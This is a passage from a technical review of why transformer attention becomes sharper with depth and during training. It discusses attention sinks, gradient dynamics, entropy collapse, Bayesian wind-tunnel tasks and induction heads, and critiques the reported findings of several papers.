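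The gate has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each component of the vector. On four example prompts, the average value was about 0.87 to 0.89 at the first pass, fell to its lowest around the second, and then rose. Over a larger set of text, it was about 0.82 at the second and third passes and 0.87 at the sixth. The model therefore replaces the largest share of its state in the early-middle passes and keeps more later.

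The gate controls how much of a token's old vector survives, while attention weights control which other tokens contribute to the new one. A gate could stay at 0.82 while attention sharpened, flattened or stayed the same, so the gate's values don't show whether attention sharpens as the same layers run again. Finding out would require measuring each head's entropy at every pass.

### How much of the sharpening comes from sinks

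Agarwal et al. and Chen et al. both sum entropy over every visible token, including the first, so attention sinks count towards their measures of sharpness.

An attention sink alone could satisfy the 30% criterion. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the heads in the first layer attend to all of them equally, so their entropy is 6.64 bits. In the last layer, every head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and divides the rest equally among the other 99. Entropy falls 69%, to 2.05 bits, but the heads still don't distinguish between those 99 tokens. A weight of 45% on the first token would be enough to meet the criterion.

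The steep early fall in the three-phase profile is consistent with sinks. Xiao and colleagues found that strong attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B begins after the first two layers. Weakening sinks might also explain some of the later rises, because entropy goes up when a head moves weight from the first token to many others. Neither explanation is certain, because average entropy doesn't show which tokens received the weight. Chen and colleagues describe the sharpest heads in Qwen3-0.6B as mostly showing sink behaviour, but also as attending to nearby tokens, which can make attention sharp without a sink.

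A simple check would be to leave out the first token, rescale the other weights to add up to 1, and recalculate the entropy. In the 100-token example, the rescaled weights are all equal, so the apparent sharpening disappears. If the recalculated entropy still fell with depth, the heads would be narrowing their attention among the other tokens. Sinks elsewhere in the text would have to be left out too.

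Nishat and colleagues used a similar method for T5Gemma, keeping only the attention that the decoder gave to the test grid and rescaling it so that a sink at the start of the prompt couldn't lower the entropy. The sharp fall in entropy after training on large grids is therefore better evidence of selection within the grid than an unadjusted curve would be, but it doesn't rule out a sink inside the grid.

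### How general sharpening is

In most of the models measured, attention is sharper near the end of the network than at the start. This holds across several model families and for both full multi-head and grouped-query attention, but the size of the change varies widely, and T5Gemma's attention was about equally sharp across layers after training on small grids. There is much less evidence that each layer is sharper than the one before. Pythia-12B and the Mistral models don't follow that pattern, Chen and colleagues found that attention became less sharp between some layers in all three of their models, and the two accounts of Llama-3.2-1B disagree.

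The evidence also doesn't cover the largest models. The biggest in the focusing test were Pythia-12B and Mixtral-8×7B, and Agarwal and colleagues say that models with 70 to 400 billion parameters still need testing. The result may not hold for them, since the larger of the two Pythia models didn't show the steady pattern that the smaller one did.

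## How training concentrates attention

A transformer usually starts training with small random matrices, so the scores within each head are nearly equal and attention is diffuse. Training then adjusts the matrices by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss (the error that training minimises) would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive how this changes the scores and values of a single head in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*.

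### The gradient of a score

At one position, a head has weights α₁ to αₙ, value vectors v₁ to vₙ and an output g = Σ αⱼvⱼ. Let L be the loss and let u = ∂L/∂g be the error gradient, the direction in which moving the output would raise the loss fastest. For each visible token j, define:

bⱼ = u · vⱼ

Since g is a weighted sum, bⱼ equals ∂L/∂αⱼ, the rate at which the loss rises as token j gets more weight. Agarwal and colleagues call b "compatibility", which is confusing because a high b is harmful. It means the token's value vector points the same way as the error.

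The softmax prevents a head from changing one weight alone. Raising the score sₖ raises αₖ and lowers all the other weights:

∂αⱼ/∂sₖ = αⱼ(δⱼₖ − αₖ)

Here δⱼₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by bⱼ and summing over all tokens gives the effect of the score on the loss:

∂L/∂sₖ = Σⱼ bⱼαⱼ(δⱼₖ − αₖ) = αₖ(bₖ − b̄), where b̄ = Σⱼ αⱼbⱼ

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so a token's score rises if its b is below the attention-weighted mean b̄ and falls if its b is above it.

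Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their b values are −1, 0 and 1. The mean b̄ is −0.3. One step of size 1 on the scores has this effect:

| Token | Weight before | b | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −1 | −0.35 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Attention entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.31 bits. Token B loses weight even though its b is zero, because attending to A gives a better result.

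The rule increases attention to helpful tokens, which doesn't always make attention more concentrated. For example, if C had started with most of the weight, the rule would at first have spread the head's attention more evenly.

### How attention and values specialise together

Training also changes the value vectors. With learning rate η, and with i running over all the positions that can attend to token j, the update is:

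Δvⱼ = −η Σᵢ αᵢⱼuᵢ

Each position pushes the value vector away from its own error gradient, and it pushes harder the more attention it gives to that token.

In the example, suppose that only one position attends to these tokens, u has length 1, and the values also take a step of size 1. Token A has a weight of 0.5, so its b falls by 0.5, to −1.5. The b of token B falls to −0.3 and that of C to 0.8. If u stays the same, the next gradient on A's score is −0.37, compared with −0.32 if the values hadn't moved.

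Training concentrates attention through a feedback loop. When a token helps a position's prediction, that position attends to it more. The extra attention gives the position more influence over the token's value vector, and the improved value vector attracts still more attention. The loop weakens as the prediction improves, because the error gradient shrinks. It can also stall if several positions use the same token but have conflicting errors, because they share one value vector.

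The scores stop changing once the tokens that the head attends to have equal b, but the values keep changing as long as some error remains. Agarwal and colleagues use this to explain why, in their synthetic tasks, attention maps settled early while the model's probabilities continued to improve.

They also simulated the process with one head, five positions and three classes. Over about 100 steps, attention concentrated on a few positions and the loss fell smoothly. However, the inputs and correct classes were random, so there was no rule to discover. Attention can therefore concentrate while a model only memorises examples, so concentration during training isn't by itself evidence of inference.

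### The analogy with expectation–maximisation

Agarwal and colleagues compare these dynamics with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a mixture of clusters to data. EM alternates between two steps. The E-step calculates the probability that each cluster produced each data point, called the cluster's responsibility for that point. The M-step moves each cluster's centre to the average of the data points, weighted by these responsibilities. In the analogy, attention weights correspond to the responsibilities, and value vectors to the centres.

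They concede that the correspondence with EM is "structural rather than variational". EM improves an explicit likelihood at every round, and they derive no such objective for attention. EM also moves its centres towards the data, whereas value vectors change in response to errors passed back from the loss. Ordinary training updates attention and values at the same time instead of alternating between them.

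To test the idea, they trained a single head to predict a "sticky" Markov chain, a random sequence drawn from eight symbols in which each symbol has a 30% chance of repeating. Otherwise the chain moves to another symbol, more often a nearby one. At each step in the sequence, the head received a noisy vector for the previous symbol. The "EM-like" schedule differed from standard gradient descent only in its learning rate for the values, which was ten times as high. Each schedule ran for 1,000 training steps with five random seeds.

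| | EM-like schedule | Standard gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 1.970 | 2.058 |
| Entropy of predictions | 1.998 | 2.077 |
| Accuracy | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Steps to reach a loss of 2.058 | 430 | 1,000 |

The faster, EM-like schedule clearly helped, but Agarwal and colleagues overstate the results when they write that both methods approach the theoretical minimum of 1.829. They give the entropies in bits, but the numbers make sense only in nats. Guessing evenly among eight symbols has an entropy of 2.079 nats, and standard gradient descent finished close to that. It closed about 8% of the gap in loss between even guessing and the minimum, while the EM-like schedule closed about 44%.

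The result shows that faster learning of the values helps on this task, but not that training carries out EM. The comparison also had no third schedule with a higher learning rate for every parameter, which might have done just as well.

### What the derivation leaves out

The analysis covers one head in one block, with no residual stream or normalisation, and it assumes small steps of plain gradient descent. Agarwal and colleagues leave the interaction of many heads and layers to future work.

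The score equation also holds inside a deep transformer if u is the error gradient at the output of the head in question. Because the equation is the same in every layer, it can explain why a head concentrates its attention over training, but not why layer 5 should end up sharper than layer 0. Any explanation for that would have to come from differences in the error gradients and value vectors that the layers receive.

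### Sudden and gradual concentration

In some tasks, heads sharpen abruptly rather than smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on strings of 16 random bits. The model had to produce 16 new bits, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones.

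The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, as the model learned one output bit at a time. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention entropy of two heads fell sharply as they shifted from attending almost uniformly to focusing on the input bits that mattered for one output. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct bits, the model learned the whole task almost at once, so finding which bits to attend to had been the main obstacle.

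The task itself probably causes the plateaus. Knowing one or two of the three bits gives no information about the answer, so a partly correct attention pattern barely lowers the loss. The b values then differ little between tokens, so the scores barely change.

Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For several simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, they located the first saved checkpoint that could do the task. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from that checkpoint into the previous one recovered most of the missing performance. They excluded heads that were turning into attention sinks. The models were small, and the researchers say that more sophisticated skills may develop differently.

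The change looks more gradual across whole layers. Chen and colleagues trained a 16-layer, 573-million-parameter model from scratch and tracked the entropy of every head. Early in training, average entropy fell in all layers, while the order of the layers from most to least diffuse stayed largely the same.

They also report that heads differentiate first in deeper layers. They measured the variance of entropy among the heads of each layer, which surged and then declined in deep layers but rose slowly in shallow ones. The first layer was an exception, because all its heads remained almost completely diffuse throughout training. This variance doesn't measure sharpness, since it is zero both when all heads in a layer are equally sharp and when all are uniform. The finding therefore shows when heads in a layer became different from one another in a single training run, but not which layers sharpen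 first.

### When later layers sharpen too soon

Concentrated attention in the later layers can be harmful early in training. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Less Is More* that these layers may become fixed on patterns in the residual stream before the earlier layers' outputs to it have stabilized.

Such a commitment is hard to undo because the gradient with respect to a token's score contains the factor αₖ, the token's attention weight. A token with little weight is therefore slow to recover, however useful it would be. Suppose a head gives 98% of its weight to the worst of three tokens, with b = 1, and 1% each to tokens with b = 0 and b = −1. One step of size 1 raises the score of the best token (b = −1) by only 0.02, compared with 0.33 if the weights were equal.

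Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation on a 20-layer GPT-style model with 270 million parameters. Early in training, they cut the learning rate of only the query and key matrices in the upper half of the model to a quarter of its usual value. Average perplexity over three runs improved from 26.80 to 26.30. Halving the learning rate of the whole model worsened it to 31.42, so slower learning in general didn't cause the gain. The lower layers still matured 3% of the way through training, but attention in the upper layers became sharp at 20% instead of 3%.

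The change also made the model rely less on selective attention in its upper layers. Zhu and colleagues set the queries and keys there to zero, which makes all scores equal and attention uniform. At the end of training, this raised the ordinary model's perplexity by 146.1 and the modified model's by only 17.4. The two models had the same architecture and training text, and the modified one performed slightly better. The damage from disabling a component can therefore depend on the order in which a model learned things as well as on what the task requires.

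In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, the slower learning rate improved perplexity by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the difference to the model's gated feed-forward sublayers, which multiply two projections of the input together. These sublayers wrote less to the residual stream early in training, so the upper layers had a smaller unstable signal to concentrate their attention on.

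### Entropy collapse

Extreme concentration of attention can accompany a breakdown of training. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) calls pathologically low attention entropy "entropy collapse" and reports it alongside oscillating or diverging loss. When the researchers doubled the default learning rate of a vision transformer, the entropy of all its attention fell almost to zero and training diverged.

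Zhai and colleagues also sharpened attention abruptly by multiplying all attention scores by ten partway through training. Training became unstable when they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than a model trained without the change. The experiment suggests that sudden sharpening can cause instability, but multiplying the scores also enlarges the gradients that reach the queries and keys, which could be the cause instead. Zhai and colleagues say it remains unclear whether collapse causes instability.

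They prove a lower bound on entropy that shows how quickly collapse can become possible. Let X be the matrix of input vectors for T tokens, and let σ be the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ times that of XXᵀ. (A matrix's spectral norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector.) With β = exp(−σ√(T/(T−1))), the entropy at any position satisfies:

H ≥ log(1 + (T−1)β) + σ√(T(T−1)) β / (1 + (T−1)β)

For 100 tokens, the bound is 2.48 nats when σ is 5 and 0.05 nats when σ is 10. Doubling the size of the matrices' product therefore allows almost complete concentration but doesn't guarantee it.

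The remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a single learned number. Attention can still sharpen, but the matrices grow more smoothly. On image classification, seven of eight training configurations diverged without σReparam, while all eight converged with it. In a translation model with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, it reduced failed runs from two out of three to none, though the BLEU score was slightly lower. Entropy still fell steadily in the stable image models, so some concentration is a normal part of successful training.

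*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) attributes collapse to the softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the scores. It finds that concentration on a single token enlarges the norm of the attention matrix, which can make gradients explode. The norm depends on where the attention goes as well as how sharp it is. If 100 positions spread their attention evenly over 100 tokens, the matrix has a spectral norm of 1. If they all put their full weight on the same token, the norm is 10. If each position attends only to itself, the norm is again 1, even though every position's entropy is zero.

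Other remedies are also meant to keep the scores from growing too large. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists several, including query–key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys before the dot product, and QK-clip, which shrinks the weights when scores pass a threshold. The language model Kimi K2 uses QK-clip, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026).

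Normalisation doesn't always contain the growth of attention scores. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that scores kept growing when a model normalised all the queries and keys in a layer together, because this limits only their combined size across heads. Normalising each head separately suppressed the growth. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that, in a model that makes predictions from tables, learned scaling factors kept growing even after normalisation.

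Strict limits also have a drawback. *QUEST* (2026) argues that query–key normalisation with one shared scaling factor restricts how much tokens can differ in sharpness. Some heads may need to be very sharp, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* suggests this is one reason scaling factors grow even in stable runs.

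## Sharpening as the elimination of hypotheses

The gradient account does not explain why later layers end up sharper than earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the step-by-step elimination of hypotheses, a process they compare with Bayesian inference.

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses given new evidence. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model's probabilities are correct or merely plausible. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial tasks whose posterior they could calculate at every step.

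### Guessing a hidden pairing

In the main task, the model has to work out a bijection, a rule that pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. Each sequence uses a newly drawn bijection, revealed one pair at a time, and the model predicts each output before seeing it. Suppose a sequence begins with 7 → 12 and 3 → 5, and the next input is 16. Its output can't be 12 or 5, because other inputs already have those outputs. The remaining 18 symbols are equally likely, so the posterior gives each a probability of 1/18.

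By step k, the sequence has used up k − 1 of the V possible outputs. The posterior is uniform over the rest, and its entropy is:

H(k) = log₂(V − k + 1)

| Step | Outputs still possible | Entropy (bits) | Drop from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.32 | – |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.17 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.46 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This curve falls by one bit only at the last step, when two possible outputs become one. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a staircase that "shrinks by one bit whenever a mapping is revealed", but their sequences end at the 19th input, before that last step. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, correct the description in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, noting that the early steps are small.

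There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections on 20 symbols, and training covered fewer than ten million sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The correct prediction depends only on which outputs have already appeared, so the model doesn't need to consider whole bijections.

The trained transformer has six layers with six heads each, a residual stream 192 numbers wide, and 2.67 million parameters. Across 2,000 new bijections, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits, though a table in the same paper gives 0.007 bits. Both figures are less than a tenth of the smallest step in the staircase, so the model's predictions reflect each new pair. The paper is wrong to call this error "smaller than single-precision numerical noise", because single-precision arithmetic is accurate to about seven significant digits.

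Entropy alone would be a weak test, because a model could spread its probability evenly over 18 symbols and include the two it should have excluded. The researchers also compared the full distributions and found that the model misplaced less than 3% of its probability.

### Tracking a hidden state

The second task uses hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step. There are five states and five symbols, with new random probabilities for every sequence. A ten-token header encodes these probabilities, and after each symbol the transformer has to give the probability of each hidden state.

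The forward algorithm calculates the exact posterior. It uses the transition probabilities T to move the old beliefs one step forward, multiplies each state's probability by its chance E of emitting the new symbol, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′)

For example, suppose there are two states, equally likely at first, and the process stays in its current state 90% of the time. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while state 2 emits A with 0.3 and B with 0.7. If the first symbol is A, the probability of state 1 rises to 0.73. If the next is B, that probability falls to 0.38, and the entropy of the posterior rises from 0.85 to 0.96 bits.

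A state can therefore become unlikely and then likely again, so "elimination" describes this task poorly. A model that permanently ruled out unlikely states would get the task wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues report an average error of 0.000075 bits for a nine-layer transformer on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. The error grew to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 symbols, with no sudden jump beyond the training length. They give the model's size as 2.68 million parameters, but nine layers with the widths they specify would contain about seven million.

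The experiments also compare the transformer with Mamba, an LSTM and an MLP. Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. The current input has more control over what the memory keeps in Mamba than in the LSTM. The MLP receives the whole context at once and processes it with feed-forward layers. A third task, associative recall, presents 64 cue–target pairs and then asks for the target of one cue.

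| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden-Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

The transformer's hidden-Markov error in this table is about 650 times the headline figure. The transformer used in this comparison is described as smaller, but its reported size of 2.7 million parameters is slightly larger than the other transformer's.

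The most important result for the elimination account is that the LSTM, which has no attention, does almost as well as the transformer on the bijection task. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a fixed-size memory can hold the set of outputs used so far, so the task requires only accumulating evidence. They think attention has a clearer advantage in recall, where the network has to find an item by its content. But their evidence that attention sharpens with depth comes from the bijection task, which a network can solve without attention.

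### The proposed mechanism

Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages in the transformer. Layer 0 sets up the possible answers by giving each symbol a key almost perpendicular to the others, so that a query can match one symbol without matching the rest. In the middle layers, queries align more and more with the keys of answers still consistent with the evidence. The late layers change the attention pattern little and represent the remaining uncertainty more precisely.

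They argue that throughout these stages, attention fetches the relevant information and the feed-forward sublayers do most of the numerical updating. They also count their ablation results as evidence for the stages.

### Whether the keys are unusually perpendicular

The average absolute cosine between the keys of different symbols in layer 0 was 0.052. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with 0.082 for random vectors of 192 components and report a 37% reduction. But in their companion study of language models, Agarwal and colleagues give a formula for the cosine expected between random vectors of d components:

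average |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd))

With d = 192, the formula gives 0.058, which would make the trained keys only about 10% closer to perpendicular than random ones. For the hidden-Markov model, which has a width of 256, the formula gives 0.050, while the reported random value is 0.079. The model's trained keys average 0.061, so by the formula they would be less perpendicular than random ones.

The right baseline depends on how the researchers extracted the keys. A single head's keys have only 32 components in both models, and random vectors of that size have an average cosine of 0.14. If the figures describe single heads, the trained keys are closer to perpendicular than random vectors, but the paper's comparison with vectors of 192 components would be wrong. The companion study adds to the confusion by giving cosines of 0.09–0.12 for the small models, against 0.40–0.45 for random matrices.

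Even if the difference were confirmed, it would not show that training created this arrangement to represent hypotheses. Random vectors with many components are already nearly perpendicular, so a head can distinguish 20 symbols without much specialised training.

### What attention can narrow onto

The claim that attention settles on the "feasible hypothesis keys" is hard to interpret, because a head can attend only to tokens already in the text, and in the bijection task the feasible answers are the outputs that have not yet appeared.

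In the earlier example, the model has seen 7 → 12, 3 → 5 and the input 16. Eighteen outputs remain possible, but only three of them (7, 3 and 16) appear in the text, all as inputs. The model can't attend to the other 15 because they aren't in the text.

If inputs and outputs share the same tokens, as the task definition suggests, a head could use an earlier input to represent a possible output. On average, 2.7 of the 18 remaining outputs would have such a token at step 3, 5.5 of the 11 at step 10, and 1.9 of the 2 at step 19. Attention could therefore narrow onto the possible outputs near the end of the sequence, but early on most of them would have no token to attend to.

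A head could instead attend to the outputs that have already appeared, so that the model can exclude them. But a head that covered them evenly would spread its attention more widely as the sequence went on. At step 19, attention spread evenly over the 18 used outputs would have an entropy of 4.17 bits.

This diffuse pattern could solve the task in one layer. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all earlier outputs, and each output's value vector has a 1 in a component reserved for that symbol. The head can recognise the outputs by their positions. At step 19, it returns 1/18 in the component of every used symbol and 0 in the components of the two unused ones. The feed-forward sublayer then only has to lower the score of every symbol whose component is above zero. The trained model may do something different, but the task doesn't require sharp attention or several layers.

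If the training sequences contained repeated inputs, sharp attention in layer 5 could come from looking up known answers instead of eliminating unknown ones. The paper's definition of the task allows each input only once per sequence, yet its plots of eight test sequences show entropy falling to nearly zero when an input reappears. When an input repeats, its answer is already in the text, so a head should put most of its weight on the earlier pair.

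Researchers could settle this by measuring how much of each head's attention weight goes to earlier inputs, outputs already used, the current token and the separators between pairs. Comparing sequences with and without repeats would show whether attention still sharpens when there is nothing to look up.

### Evidence from two layers

The comparison across depth consists of two plots for the bijection model, one for layer 0 and one for layer 5. They show query–key cosines, which could become more selective while the attention weights stayed diffuse, for example if the queries and keys had small norms.

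Two layers are also too few to show that sharpening is progressive. Supporting the elimination account would require the entropy of every head's attention weights in all six layers, preferably calculated with and without attention to the first token.

The evidence for the third stage comes from comparing the model at 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. The attention maps hardly changed between these points, but predictions improved at late positions, where few answers remain possible. The attention outputs for those positions also spread out from a tight cluster into a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. It is unclear from the figure's caption whether these are the outputs of individual heads or of whole attention sublayers.

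These results fit the gradient account, in which attention settles before the values do, but they don't show that, within a single forward pass, late layers refine what the middle layers have calculated.

### What the probes measure

Agarwal and colleagues tested which sublayers update the model's beliefs using linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. They trained a probe to predict posterior entropy from the stream just before a sublayer, then applied the same probe just after it. The probe's error fell most across the feed-forward sublayers, so they concluded that these sublayers perform most of the numerical computation while attention routes information.

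The caption of the probe figure defines the plotted change so that negative values mean a smaller error, but then describes positive values as a smaller error. The paper's conclusion depends on which sign is correct.

Posterior entropy is also a poor target for a probe in the bijection task. If inputs don't repeat, the entropy depends only on the step number. The model has a learned vector for each position, so a probe could predict the entropy from position alone, even if the residual stream contained no information about which outputs were still possible. This problem also affects the smooth curve of attention outputs, because ordering them by entropy is the same as ordering them by position.

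The hidden-Markov task is a fairer test because entropy at the same position varies between sequences. For bijections, a better probe would predict whether each symbol had already appeared as an output. If the elimination account is correct, that probe should detect more excluded symbols at each successive layer.

### Correct predictions and Bayesian layers

Agarwal and colleagues prove that cross-entropy, the loss used in training, is lowest on average when a model's predictions equal the posterior, and they note that this holds for any architecture. Accurate predictions show that a network has learned the right function, but networks with very different internal steps can learn it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba tracks the hidden-Markov posterior through a different mechanism.

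The six layers also don't obviously correspond to the steps of Bayes' rule. At step 19, the model has 18 outputs to exclude, and layer 0 can attend to all of them at once. A model could exclude them all in one layer, exclude a few in each, or represent them in a form that only becomes a prediction at the end. A logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate residual stream, could help distinguish these possibilities. If the elimination account is right, the probabilities that the lens gives for used outputs should fall in stages through the network.

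Some of the researchers' later claims are more modest. In the companion study, Agarwal and colleagues use "Bayesian inference" to mean the function a transformer computes from its input, which the prediction tests measure. They also removed the direction associated with uncertainty from single layers of Pythia-410M. This disrupted the arrangement of the model's value vectors but didn't cause a proportional loss of Bayesian-like behaviour. They conclude that the arrangement is a useful readout of uncertainty but not the only place where the model computes it.

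That conclusion weakens the case for a link between geometry and computation in the small models too. Researchers may be able to read a model's uncertainty from a smooth curve of vectors ordered by entropy, even if the curve doesn't produce the model's predictions.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

Each of the original tasks fixes the kind of rule. Dalal and colleagues added tasks in which the model must also infer the kind. In one, each sequence is equally likely to follow an arbitrary bijection on 16 numbers or a rotation, which adds the same amount to every input and wraps around at 16. After two pairs that fit the same rotation, the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.94, and after three it is 0.995. The correct prediction therefore narrows to almost a single answer much faster than in the original task.

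They trained a six-layer transformer with 2.8 million parameters on several such choices, using either ordinary number tokens or symbols whose meanings changed with every sequence. For rotations with changing symbols, a header listed the symbols in order.

| Rules to distinguish | Entropy error, number tokens (bits) | Entropy error, changing symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and bijections | 0.12 | 1.28 |
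| Multiplications and bijections | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Involutions and bijections | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions and three-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Affine maps (ax + b) and bijections | 1.11 | – |

An involution swaps symbols in pairs, so if 4 becomes 9, then 9 becomes 4. A three-cycle rule cycles symbols in groups of three. The model can recognise either rule by matching symbols, without arithmetic. Changing the symbols made almost no difference.

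The model failed to recognise rotations or multiplications when the symbols kept changing meaning. Scaling the rotation model to 316 million parameters lowered its error only to 1.17 bits. When the researchers assigned arbitrary symbols but kept their meanings fixed, the error was 0.009 bits, so the constant change of meaning was the obstacle. A separate model learned to decode the header perfectly, but a model that had to combine decoding with addition was right only 18.6% of the time, against 6.25% by chance.

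The model failed on affine maps even with ordinary numbers, and it also failed on polynomials of higher degree. Increasing its size to 25 million parameters didn't help with affine maps. Dalal and colleagues leave open whether other training methods would work, since they didn't try the gradual curriculum that had sped up learning on rotations. Still, the failures show that a transformer trained to match the posterior doesn't always succeed.

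Sharp attention has a more obvious use with involutions than in the original bijection task, because the useful token is already in the text. When 9 appears as an input, a head could find the earlier pair 4 → 9 and copy the 4. Dalal and colleagues suggest that a single head might do this, but leave the head and layer ablations that would test it to future work.

Their failed rotation model also shows that a head can concentrate its attention without improving the prediction. In a version with 25 million parameters, one head in layer 0 gave 78% of its attention to the header, yet replacing the header with an incorrect one or removing it left the error unchanged.

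### Independent evidence

Two of the three people who wrote the model-selection paper also worked on the original tasks, so its successes are not an independent replication. Dalal and colleagues say they plan to release their code so that other researchers can attempt one.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) claims a much stronger theoretical link between correct predictions and internal computation. It argues that every transformer built on sigmoid functions performs a weighted form of belief propagation, a standard method of probabilistic inference, and that only one set of weights can give exact posteriors for all inputs. The uniqueness result doesn't cover the wind-tunnel models, which use softmax attention and only approximate the posterior. The belief propagation claim also applies to sigmoid transformers that predict poorly, so it doesn't help us identify which trained models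 have learned correct inference.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models behaved in a way broadly consistent with Bayesian updating when given sequences of biased coin flips. Most of the deviations came from poor starting beliefs, not faulty updates. The size of the attention weights had a negligible effect on the inference, so a larger weight didn't mean that a flip counted as stronger evidence. This doesn't rule out sharpening in other tasks, because a model can estimate a coin's bias by averaging all the flips equally, regardless of their order.

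Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed independent account of the mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state hidden Markov model and found that its attention depended mainly on distance and hardly at all on which symbols had appeared. In one model, each step further back multiplied the attention weight by about 0.55. Over a long sequence, this is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over four to five tokens, whether the evidence strongly favours one state or leaves all three plausible.

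They explain this pattern by deriving a constrained form of Bayesian updating. Exact updating works through the symbols in order, but one attention sublayer processes them all in parallel. It can approximate the posterior by starting with the probabilities expected before seeing any symbols and adding a separate correction for each one:

P(state) + Σ [P(state | symbol) − P(state)]

The attention output closely matched this approximation, and the geometry of the exact posterior appeared only after the feed-forward sublayer. This supports Agarwal and colleagues' view that feed-forward sublayers do an important part of the updating. But attention in this model combines evidence according to its age and doesn't narrow onto the states that remain likely.

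Piotrowski and colleagues used the same transition and emission probabilities for every sequence in a training run, while the wind-tunnel transformer has to read new ones from each header, which may require more selective attention. A one-layer model also can't show how attention changes with depth. Measuring the attention weights in all nine layers of the wind-tunnel model would show whether they follow the same age-based pattern or depend on the evidence.

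## Layers that depend on earlier layers

A head in a later layer can also attend sharply because an earlier layer has written information the later head uses to find its target. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Each head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can change both where a later head attends and what information it takes from there.

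### How an induction head works

The best-understood example is the induction head, which copies whatever followed the current token the last time that token appeared. Given "A B C D A", it makes B more likely as the next token. This requires two heads in different layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the A just before it and adds a mark to B's residual stream that in effect means "preceded by A". It also marks C as preceded by B, and D as preceded by C. In a later layer, the induction head at the final A produces a query that matches "preceded by A". B's key contains that mark, so the head attends to B and copies B into the prediction.

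*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single head can't do this alone. Its score for B depends only on B and the current token, and B's embedding contains no information about the token before it. One-layer models learn cruder rules. For example, if "kettle" appeared earlier and the current token is "the", a head might make "stove" more likely. These rules rely on associations from training, whereas the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

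The previous-token head puts most of its weight on one token at almost every position, so attention can be sharp even in the first layer. If the current token has appeared before, the induction head attends to the token that followed it. If not, it attends to the marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the residual stream, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

Removing the previous-token head removes the marks, so the induction head can no longer find its target. Suppose 100 tokens are visible and all have the same score except B, whose mark raises its score by 8. B then has an attention weight of 0.97, and the attention entropy is 0.42 bits. Without the mark, B's weight falls to 0.01 and the entropy rises to 6.64 bits. A real head might instead attend to the first token, and its attention would then stay concentrated but it would no longer copy B.

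*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward sublayers can perform basic induction. In its construction, the first head attends based only on relative position, and the second based only on how well queries match keys.

Trained models can be more complicated. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model relied on a single first-layer head. After fixing a software bug, they found that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

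### Testing the dependence in small models

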